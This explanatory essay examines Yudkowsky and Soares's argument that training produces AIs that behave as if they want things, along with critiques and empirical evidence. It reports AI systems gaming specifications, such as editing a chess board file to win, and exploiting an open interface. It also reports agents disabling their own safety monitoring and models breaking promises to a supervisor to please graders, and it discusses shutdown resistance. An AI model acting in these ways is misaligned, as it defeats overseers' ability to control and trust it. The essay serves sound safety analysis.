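# "Learning to Want": why Yudkowsky and Soares say capable AIs will behave as if they want things

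## What does the chapter mean by "wanting", and why would training produce it?

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Little, Brown, September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. According to Mowshowitz's (2025) review, Chapter 1 divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, which means choosing actions that move the world toward a particular outcome. Chapter 2 explains that engineers grow modern AIs through an automatic process rather than designing them part by part. In Chapter 3, "Learning to Want", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a process that grows an AI good enough at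 hard tasks will also grow one that behaves as if it wants things. Chapter 4 covers what it would want, and Chapter 5 covers what that would mean for people.

### How training shapes a network

A modern AI model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together determine which output follows from which input. The weights start out random and the output is junk. Gradient descent is the method that improves them. A computer runs the network on an example, expresses how bad the output was as a single number (the loss), and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that number. Then it moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

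new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that the computer only repeats this operation, billions of times over billions of weights. Engineers don't decide what a given weight is for, and nobody can tell afterwards by looking at it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, remarks that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they add up to.

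For a language model the first examples are pieces of human text, and the loss measures how badly the network predicted what came next. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it needs no model answer to copy. The system makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and gradient descent shifts the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the simplest versions of the method the whole attempt shares the credit. Suppose a model repairs a program on its third approach, after two dead ends. The update strengthens the repair that worked, and it also strengthens carrying on after a dead end. (It strengthens the dead ends too, but over many attempts those tend to average out, since they turn up in failures at least as often as in successes.)

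The argument of Chapter 3 depends on this side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when developers demand ever better performance on ever harder and less familiar problems, gradient descent makes the AI more and more "the sort of thing that plots and plans" (quoted by the blogger cipher in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*).

### A definition that leaves feelings out

Soares gave an earlier form of the idea two years before the book, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven "agents" would admit their mistake. He replied that the models of the day were also poor at long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps and involve surprises along the way. His examples were large, novel engineering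 projects and a long fiction series with a lot of foreshadowing. In his view, the weakness at such tasks and the lack of apparent desire were more or less the same fact, so anyone who expected the weakness to disappear should also expect the desire to show up.

"Learning to Want" defines wanting by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles.

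A chess engine is the clearest example. A strong one will checkmate you whether you play aggressively, defend, or open with something absurd. Saying that it can win however you move is the same as saying that it can steer the board into positions where you have lost. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Stockfish, a leading chess program. In the lines Kraus quotes, they say that when Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, they will describe it as "wanting" to win.

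An ordinary blender, by contrast, wants nothing. If it is filled with oranges, it blends oranges. Soares borrows Yudkowsky's example of a blender that spits out the oranges, crawls to the pantry, loads itself with apples and plugs itself into the wall. People would start to talk about that machine's goals, and they wouldn't need a theory of how it worked inside to do so. It differs from the ordinary blender in how many disturbances it can absorb and still end up blending apples, so wanting in this sense comes in degrees.

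The chapter's use of "wanting" does not depend on an AI having feelings. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, leaves open whether an AI would have anything like human desires. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page there, describes IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as behaving as though it wanted to win while having no passion for chess.

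### From a rock to a planner

In *The Road to Wanting*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares use a series of cases, starting with a rock, to explain why this sort of behaviour would turn up in animals or machines. A rock on a hillside tends downward, and a physicist might say loosely that it wants to reach the centre of the Earth. But if it rolls into a ravine halfway down, it stays there. Yudkowsky and Soares would start to say that the rock wanted something only if it kept changing course to avoid the ravines and get to the bottom.

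Unlike the rock, a thermostat has feedback. It switches on the heating when the house falls below 70°F and the air conditioning when it rises above 74°F, which keeps the house in that range in both cold and hot weather. The mechanism can be as simple as two strips of metal welded together, which bend as they warm and trip a switch. "Learning to Want" adds that a researcher who had never heard of thermostats would find that cold weather has almost no effect on indoor temperature but a large effect on gas consumption. This is roughly how an outsider would measure behavioural wanting, by looking for an outcome that stays steady while the effort behind it varies.

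A thermostat doesn't predict or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The engineer who designed it did predict that heating would warm the house, and Yudkowsky and Soares insist on distinguishing the designer from the device. Deep Blue likewise steered a chessboard, while the IBM engineers who built it were after scientific fame and promotion. Gradient descent plays roughly the same role for a network as the engineer does for the thermostat, except that gradient descent doesn't foresee anything.

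The next case, a digger wasp (*Sphex*), adds learning from failure, at least sometimes. The wasp drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times with the same result. A version of the story that spread among computer scientists ends there, but Fabre then tried another colony of the same species, where a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

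Yudkowsky and Soares say the wasp that broke the pattern behaves as though she can reason from "this failed last time" to "this will fail again". They caution that she may have been following slightly less rigid reflexes, that nobody can decode her neurons to check, and that it would be strange for two colonies of one species to differ greatly in intellect. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence about the minds of wasps, but it illustrates the difference between running a script and changing the script when it stops working, and a behavioural definition depends only on that difference.

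The beaver example introduces a model of the world. A spider might have fifty thousand neurons in total, and its web-building probably consists largely of fixed instructions. A beaver's cortex has room to represent a dam, the water behind it and the effect of putting a branch in a particular place, so the beaver can perhaps treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work. If the first twigs are rotten and snap, it can learn to expect the same of others with that colour and texture, and fetch different ones. That lesson is useful in any plan that involves twigs, whereas the wasp's lesson concerned one step of one routine. Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that they are speculating, and they expect ethologists to protest that they have undersold the beaver.

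The last step in the series is search over plans. A planner represents a state of the world that does not yet exist, predicts where each possible action would lead, takes the one that leads closest to that state, and repeats the process when something unexpected happens. This ability doesn't have to appear all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that brains use energy, so if flexibility were useful only at the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's. Mice have larger brains, so a little planning must be useful. This is a decent argument that a blind process that rewards results can produce planning in small steps, but it does not yet give a reason to think gradient descent will do the same.

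### Why planning and persistence score well

Chapter 3 illustrates the reason with two drivers. One memorises routes as rules, such as "sharp left at the gas station". The other learns the street map and works out routes from it. With ten places, to use illustrative numbers that aren't from the book, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered trips, so the first driver has 90 lists of turns to learn. An eleventh place adds 20 more. The second driver learns one map that covers all 90 trips, and adds one location to it for the eleventh place. If a road closes, every memorised route that uses it fails at that point, and the list of turns doesn't help the first driver find a way round. The second driver can cross the road off the map and look for another route.

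A network in training is in a similar position. It has a finite number of weights and has to do well on a growing variety of problems, many of which will appear only once. Past some point, storing a map and a method of searching it takes fewer weights than memorizing every route, and it also works for trips that weren't in training, which memorizing does not.

A driver with a map also needs a destination and a way to tell which routes reach it. *The Road to Wanting* describes the combination as a world-model together with "a plan-searching engine embodying an outcome evaluator", and the evaluator is the part that corresponds to wanting. Planning needs a target while it is under way, but the example doesn't settle whether anything in the system must keep a target of its own between jobs, and critics of the chapter challenge it on this point. A taxi driver with a perfect map takes a new destination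 from every passenger and drops it at the end of the ride.

The second part of the mechanism is the length of the task. As another illustration that is not from the book, suppose a task has 20 obstacles and a system must get past every one to earn any score.

| Chance of passing each obstacle | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12% |
| 99% | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% |

On a task with a single obstacle, the two systems would be hard to tell apart, succeeding 90% and 99% of the time. Over 20 obstacles, the better one succeeds almost seven times as often. It need not be any cleverer. If a system passes an obstacle 90% of the time and makes one fresh attempt of the same quality whenever it fails, it gets through with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. So if a developer scores a model on long tasks, and the model sometimes tries again after a failure and sometimes gives up, reinforcement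 learning will strongly favour trying again. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, because a second approach often fails for the same reason as the first, so the effect is weaker in practice but still favours trying again.

The amount of persistence a valuable task needs is less certain than the arithmetic. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss medical problems that may need different amounts of it. Alzheimer's disease might yield to a simple drug that an AI with good intuitions could find without much strategy. They think cancer is more likely to need a driven AI, though they are not sure. They are confident that only a dogged, strategic system could solve ageing. Their broader point is that AI companies will keep moving toward the harder problems.

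Yudkowsky and Soares call tenacity "a property of moves that win" and not primarily a property of a mind. cipher, who quotes the phrase, thinks this is exactly backwards because people read intention into a win after the event, when the machine may simply have been lucky. That is a fair objection to any single success, but it is weaker against a record of successes. A system that relies on luck is unlikely to get past 20 obstacles in a row, and the definition of wanting already requires the system to reach the outcome from many starting points. cipher also observes that nobody thinks a supercomputer's weather model wants to win. That is true, but the definition excludes weather models because they predict the weather without steering it.

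A more awkward problem is that the argument may be true by definition. Soares himself calls his claim almost tautological. If wanting an outcome means reaching it reliably despite obstacles, then an AI that reliably finishes long tasks despite obstacles wants to finish them, and no evidence about AI could show otherwise. Evidence could, however, disprove the claim that this persistence spreads from one kind of task to others. Training on thousands of different tasks might produce thousands of separate skills, with the AI persistent only at the tasks each skill covers, or it might produce one general disposition to overcome obstacles. Mowshowitz presents the second possibility as the core of the chapter. In his account, skills come with a kind of "proto-want", and since training on one thing affects everything else in the network, wanting to succeed at one type of task becomes wanting to succeed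 at tasks in general. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which got around a fault in a security test that it had no special training for.

The street map gives some reason to expect spreading, since shared machinery takes fewer resources than separate machinery. Experiments would have to determine how general the shared machinery becomes. The slogan Kraus quotes from the book, that a mind which "is being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want", conflates the safe reading with the risky one.

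### What it wants, and what happens at the off switch

Chapter 3 argues that success at hard tasks brings wanting with it. Two further claims are needed before any of this sounds dangerous, and the book leaves them to later chapters, although the 2023 post packed all three into a couple of pages. (A commenter who assessed the post for the forum LessWrong's review of 2023 separated them again, and complained that the mixture gave readers the impression of a case for doom which Soares had not actually made.)

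What the AI wants need not be what its developers trained it for. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", argues this mainly from evolution. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors for one result, the spread of their genes. It produced creatures who wanted hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends, because in the ancestral environment people who chased those things left more descendants. Then the environment changed, and humans invented birth control. Selection had favoured genes that spread, but the humans it produced had been pursuing other things all along. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page of the book's website, applies the point to an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might have acquired a preference for red barns, bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks from the owner. All of these lead to a red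 barn during training, so scoring the AI on red barns would not show which preference it had acquired.

Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, inspect the results, add clever test cases and change course, and no firms that needed a useful product and had to obey the law. This is a good objection, and it bears on how far an AI's target will stray from the intended one, but not on Chapter 3's claim that there will be some target. If anything, that claim is easier to defend without the analogy with evolution, since the argument from maps and obstacles would be the same if humans had turned out to want nothing except descendants.

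The other claim is that a system good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Soares ends his argument with this claim, comparing the person at the switch to one more wrench in the AI's plans. In the book, it belongs with Chapter 5's discussion of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. *Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of drivers, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel, wherever they are going. An AI would have a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct, if a goal it was pursuing would probably go unachieved once it stopped.

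Resistance to shutdown does not follow from behavioural wanting alone, as the chapter's own examples show. A thermostat does not resist being unplugged, and neither does Stockfish, although it can beat any human at chess. Stockfish models only the 64 squares and the pieces on them, so no search over moves can find a way to protect its power supply. To resist shutdown, a planner needs a model of the world that includes itself and the people who can stop it, and an evaluator that ranks finishing the job above letting them stop it. The LessWrong commenter thought the ranking could go the other way, since an AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and the second want might prevail where they conflict. Keeping the AI and the people who can stop it out of its model is harder. An AI is itself a program, and one that runs other people's servers has to know that programs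 can stop and who is able to stop them.

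## Can an AI be highly capable without wanting anything?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, thinks an AI could be like the taxi driver who stops caring about each destination when the ride ends. He made the argument in the comments on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Suppose a model is good at answering the question "Which action would bring about the most X?" It may answer just as well if you ask about Y instead. Such a model can predict the consequences of actions without wanting X or Y. Ordinary software can ask it the question, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again until a long task is done.

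That arrangement wants X by Soares's definition, because it keeps pursuing X despite obstacles. Christiano accepted that use of the word but objected that arguments for AI risk need a stronger claim, that people can neither control what the AI wants nor test for it. If an AI wants whatever the prompt names, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. He called the move from the weak sense to the strong one a sleight of hand.

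Two experiments would distinguish these senses of wanting. The first would vary the obstacles while keeping the instruction fixed, and a system that still reached X would want X in Soares's sense. The second would change the instruction from X to Y while keeping the situation fixed. Christiano's model would switch to Y. A system that kept steering toward X, or only pretended to switch, would want X in the sense that matters for risk. The arithmetic of a task with 20 obstacles predicts success in the first experiment but doesn't predict the result of the second.

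### Asking again at every step

One commenter answered Christiano with an older argument of Soares's, that the world is too large and surprising to plan for in advance. A biologist can't write down today what to do after every possible result. If a project had 30 experiments with four possible outcomes each, a complete plan would have 4³⁰ branches, about a billion billion. The practical alternative is a reasoner that runs during the project and handles only the results that come in. So an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, would fail at such a project, recommend running another reasoner during it, or ask for a stream of observations and return one hard-to-interpret action at a time. Soares thought calling the last kind of system an oracle would give people false comfort.

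This shows that something has to keep thinking until the job is finished, but not that it has to carry a target of its own from one step to the next. Christiano's side made this point, arguing that you can ask again at every step. One of them described an AI working on a six-month objective while a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how well the actions seem to serve the objective. Training on those ratings would more plausibly produce an AI that wants a good rating for the hour than one that wants the result in six months. It is unclear how much this would reduce performance.

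Another reply concerned where to draw the boundary of the system. If you draw a box around the language model alone, you may find no worrying wants inside. Draw it around the model together with the software that keeps prompting it, and the whole may pursue an outcome quite stubbornly. As problems get harder, developers have reason to hand the whole system more responsibility for clearing obstacles. They could end up with something dangerous without ever training a network that had goals of its own. (The commenter who set this out was reconstructing Soares's side and doubted the conclusion.)

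A defender of Soares agreed that a system would be safe if it wanted only what its prompt said and reasoned in text that people could read. But the defender said that such a system would still want things, and that whether people can see and redirect those wants is a separate, later question. This is a reasonable way to define wanting, but it concedes most of what Christiano was asking for, because the fact that an AI wants things is then no reason for alarm by itself.

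One of Christiano's allies made a concession too, granting that the reassurance holds only while an agent's drive comes mainly from prompts and software that people wrote, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could remove it. This matters because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning. Christiano thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that accompanied reward in training. He expected this reward-seeking to grow with competence in general, and didn't think long tasks played a special role.

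### The tipped chessboard

Stockfish seems to plan superbly without wanting to win. It will beat any human at chess, but if its opponent tips the board over, it won't pick up the pieces or ask for a rematch.

The definition of wanting refers to "many" starting points and "many" obstacles, and chess shows that it matters which ones. Stockfish steers toward checkmate from practically any legal position and against any legal reply, but it does nothing outside that range. Whether it wants to win therefore depends on which disturbances count. Yudkowsky's blender, which crawls to the pantry for apples, seems to want something in a fuller sense mainly because the range of situations it can handle includes kitchens.

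The range of obstacles an AI can handle depends heavily on its training. A chess engine meets only chess positions, while an AI that maintains a company's servers meets crashed programs, expired passwords and colleagues who have changed their minds, and it fails at the job if it can't cope with them. Disruptions like the tipped board are routine for a software agent. Still, recovering from a crash is different from overriding a person who says stop. A developer can score an agent on doing the first and not the second, deliberately leaving a gap in the range. The chess example doesn't show whether that gap would last as the agent got more capable.

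The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks today's systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". That is true of a bare language model, but a few lines of code can keep it running by prompting it again whenever it stops. And a model that does nothing between tasks can still be very persistent during one.

### Capability without a single agent

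Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that people expect AI to have drives because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. Animals that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals can do. Training selects weights and network designs for how well they perform tasks, not for whether the system survives. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", in which the AI applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He adds in a footnote that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

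He also describes how to organise such systems for very large projects, under the name Structured Agency Architecture. Some models draft competing plans as documents that commit nobody to anything. Other models criticise the plans from several angles, and people choose one or ask for revisions. Further models carry out particular tasks with a fixed budget and fixed authority, while another group monitors progress and reports back so that people can change the plan. Drexler limits what each model may do and spend, but not how intelligent it is. No model has to last beyond its task, and developers can still keep what the copies learn by pooling the experience of many copies into one update that all of them share.

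In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version says that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour, and that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. Both versions list reinforcement learning as one way such behaviour can arise. His position is therefore milder than the original title suggests, and his point about survival hardly applies to Chapter 3. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires training to reward getting things done despite obstacles, not survival itself, and Drexler agrees that training selects for performance on tasks.

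His organisational proposal is the more serious challenge. Drexler argues that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, whereas he needs only one design that does not. One working example would refute the claim that competence cannot come without dangerous wanting. (The organisation as a whole would still want the outcome in Soares's sense, but people would choose the outcome.) To answer the book's larger claim, however, he would have to show that nobody will build a dangerous agent. If one company runs its AIs as a committee with human decision points, and a competitor hands the whole job to a single agent because that is faster, the first company's design does not protect anyone from the competitor's agent.

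### Following instructions instead of pursuing outcomes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts more of the book's premises than Drexler does. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he grants that AIs may end up with strange motives, and that an AI which optimised the whole future very hard for slightly wrong goals would leave a world of almost no value to humans. But he thinks people should aim to build AIs that follow instructions safely, without resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than AIs whose long-term goals are good enough to optimise that hard.

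Safety of this kind depends mostly on how an AI judges its actions, and less on which outcomes it prefers. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with a rule against lying. The agent won't say something it judges to be a lie, even if it foresees that refraining will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimise lies would tell the first one to avoid the other five. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would accept an instruction to shut down, while an AI that tried to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to refuse.

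He thinks this target leaves much more room for error. Image classifiers can fail on doctored pictures that would fool no human, which suggests they recognise cats in a rather alien way, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses. An AI with alien motives might similarly behave acceptably on the inputs it meets. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly and then treat this as if it meant catastrophe.

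The reason for expecting long-term goals that Carlsmith takes most seriously is that companies want AIs to carry out long projects. He replies that wanting results over years is very different from wanting to rearrange the galaxies. He adds that an AI could work toward a ten-year result simply because it was instructed to, and that other copies of the same AI would have different instructions. He compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it.

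Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that long-term ambition would arise by accident. In Chapter 5 of the book, they say that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. This argument depends heavily on the number of preferences. If each had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended (again an illustrative figure), an AI with 50 preferences would have at least one open-ended preference with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, compared with 5% for an AI with a single preference, such as one for reward. Carlsmith finds no strong argument in the book that the number will be large.

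Even an AI with some ambition might not act on it. Carlsmith weighs ambition against the AI's satisfaction with the best permitted option, its aversion to the methods a takeover would require, and its fear of failing. Ambition automatically outweighs the rest only if taking over has practically no downside for the AI. That may be a fair assumption about a vastly superhuman system, but it is a poor one for the AIs of intermediate ability that Carlsmith hopes will help with safety research.

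Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will tend to drop this sort of rule-following because it is incoherent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. Carlsmith answers that an agent with a rule against lying need not have circular preferences at any one time. Its priorities change over time, since today it cares about not lying today and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow, which is consistent with the theorems.

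The more practical difficulty is that rules get in the way of results. If you tell an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying, a good planner may find true statements that mislead people just as well as lies. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour", meaning the plan closest to the forbidden one that the rule fails to cover. It is also hard to decide how strong the rule should be. A large enough prize will outweigh a rule that is too weak, but an absolute rule may make the AI so preoccupied with the remotest chance of lying that it stops being useful. Carlsmith admits both problems, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power.

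Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers is weakest here, because a planner, unlike a classifier, might search for ways around its own restrictions. He says the comparison sets aside AIs that behave well in training to mislead their developers. A commenter under *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post whose optimism also rests on instruction-following, thought it obvious that the dynamics push AIs away from following instructions. Carlsmith's essay doesn't disprove that, but he is right that the book needs to argue for it.

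The LessWrong commenter who reviewed Soares's post thought there were three ways, at least in principle, for AI to avoid the bad ending. The first is to give the AI a competing want to act with integrity, which is close to Carlsmith's proposal. The second is to shape what the AI wants so that betraying people never looks attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. The commenter mentioned supervising the AI's process, much like the hourly ratings above, as a possible method that was sound in principle, but was sceptical about the practicalities. The third is to not build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, and to keep humans in the loop despite the economic pressure to remove them.

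### Passive and lazy AIs

In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI could be like a screwdriver, which doesn't go on turning screws after you put it down. They doubt it, because passivity conflicts with usefulness and because developers don't know how to train any temperament into an AI robustly.

The conflict with usefulness is the better supported of the two. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some AIs have acted a bit lazy and that labs retrained them to push harder. The LessWrong reviewer added that investors complain that language models can't run a company, and that people are working to fix this. Carlsmith concedes that at least some AIs will have to pursue long-term results.

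But an AI that isn't passive can still respect limits. A builder can work through every difficulty in a job and still stop at the edge of the property, and most customers would pay more for a builder who does. The commercial argument shows that companies will want an AI to persist within a task, but it gives them no reason to want one that keeps going after the customer has cancelled the job.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite two incidents as evidence that developers can't control temperament. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, probably because it was instructed to portray diversity. Both cases show that instructions can have ugly side effects, but they are weak evidence about whether *training* can produce a lasting disposition,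 since each problem apparently came from an instruction. The retraining of the lazy models suggests that developers can control temperament, because the labs wanted a different one and, at least on the surface, got it.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large international effort to penalise an AI in training whenever it tries harder than a problem requires. They predict that this would produce a superficial fix that would fail once developers had pushed the AI far enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They describe this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. It may be true, but it is a prediction about superintelligence, and the labs' experience with today's models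 can't do much to confirm it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument in *Can we just make it lazy?*, which supposes that training an AI to be lazy works. A very lazy person who saw an easy way to create a hard-working servant might well do it. Suppose a job would take a lazy AI 100 hours, and building a more driven AI to do the job would take 1,000. The lazy AI does the job itself. If it becomes skilled enough to build the other AI in 10 hours, building it takes less effort than doing the job. So laziness alone becomes less safe as ability grows, even if the laziness is sincere. Carlsmith answers that creating a disobedient successor is another kind of rogue behaviour, and that if developers can train an AI not to resist shutdown, they can plausibly train it not to do this either. That would take an aversion to particular actions, which a reluctance to work does not provide.

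## What have AI systems shown so far?

Soares claims that success at long tasks and apparent desire are more or less the same fact. This can be read as a forecast that AIs will look more driven as they get better at long tasks. A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* asked for predictions that could turn out false and offered a rival one, that AIs would do such tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness".

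The commenter tried to make this precise by predicting, with 70% confidence, that by 1 December 2025 AIs would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could do it. The commenter expected most real-world agency to come from software that keeps telling the model to plan, criticise the plan and carry on, and little from the model itself. Another commenter replied that nearly all the disagreement was about the word "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure.

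An AI can look driven for different reasons. It may persist at a task someone assigned. It may be reward-seeking, which means it tries to score well with whatever grades it, even where its users or developers want something else. Or it may have a stable goal of its own, which it keeps when the task, the instructions and the grader all change. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

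### Persistence at assigned tasks

The example in Chapter 3 is from 2024, when OpenAI was testing o1, one of the early models that reason in text before answering, on security exercises that involve breaking into a computer to find a hidden string of text. In one exercise the target computer had failed to start, so there was nothing to break into. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the model searched the network for the cause and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target in a way that made the copy print the hidden text.

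OpenAI called this behavior benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also said the episode showed key elements of instrumental convergence, because when o1's original approach was blocked, it gained access to more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that a model's persistence carries over to situations it wasn't trained for.

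These readings are compatible, because a good system administrator would also restart a broken server. But the system card describes an incident and gives no rate, so we can't tell from it how often o1 gave up in similar cases. Nobody had told o1 to leave the server alone, so the incident also doesn't show whether it would have overridden a person.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured how often language models tried to cheat at chess in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave the models access to a computer's command line and told them to beat a powerful chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games, for instance by rewriting the file that stored the pieces' positions, and won that way in 6%. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,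 which did not have the same training in long reasoning, tried only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play would not work.

The engine in these games was Stockfish, which played far better chess than o1-preview but could not do anabout an opponent who edited the board. The language model could act on a wider range of obstacles, and it acted on some of them. The pattern across the models also fits Soares's forecast, though only four models were compared. The instruction was to win and did not forbid editing files, so some of the attempts may have been a literal reading of it rather than a sign of special determination.

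Those models are now long out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

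AI systems now have much of the ability that Soares and the commenter both expected, about sixteen times as much as a year earlier by this measure. That doesn't settle which of them was right. An agent that reliably finishes freelance projects wants to finish them by Soares's definition, but its score doesn't show whether it would have stopped if the client had asked.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought the behavior might be benign over-persistence but could not satisfactorily explain it.

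### Working for the grader

An AI that does a job because you asked behaves the same as one that does it for a good score, as long as the grader scores what you wanted. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deceptive behaviour, found a way to tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too.

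They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, that treated the claim as true. Putting the claim in a prompt would not have worked, because a capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. One copy of the model learned that graders reward one way of writing code, while users (or OpenAI's leadership) prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AIs respond to them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

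The measure compares the two copies:

grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't) − (how often it uses that style when the other party likes it and the grader doesn't)

Suppose one copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%. The gap is then 40 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model follows the other party's preference. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that graders like a style might reasonably infer that users like it too.

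Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of o3, a successor to o1, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test had a moral element. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not complete the task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

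| Snapshot of o3 | It believes the grader rewards finishing the task | It believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late snapshot had broken its promise close to 87% of the time. It was able to keep a promise, and did so nine times in ten once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

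Two tests give some reason to trust the method. The team trained three models, each to please one known party (users, the grader or the leadership), and the measure correctly identified that party every time on short programming tasks. The team also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat on its tests. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

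The promise-keeping test comes close to the experiment that would separate Christiano's two senses of wanting. The user's request stayed the same and only the model's belief about the grader changed, and the late snapshot did what it believed the grader would reward. A model like that has a target that its prompt didn't set, so you can't fully control what it wants by rewriting the prompt. Christiano had expected this particular target. The result fits less well with the commenter's view that agency would come mostly from the surrounding software, because the early and late snapshots faced the same tests and the difference between them came from training.

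This doesn't refute the commenter, who predicted the absence of *general* goal-directedness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* limits its claims to the coding situations it tested and reports that the trend is stronger in some evaluations than in others. A model might attend closely to graders when it writes code and hardly at all in conversation. Safety training, which these snapshots never had, might also weaken the tendency or teach the model to hide it.

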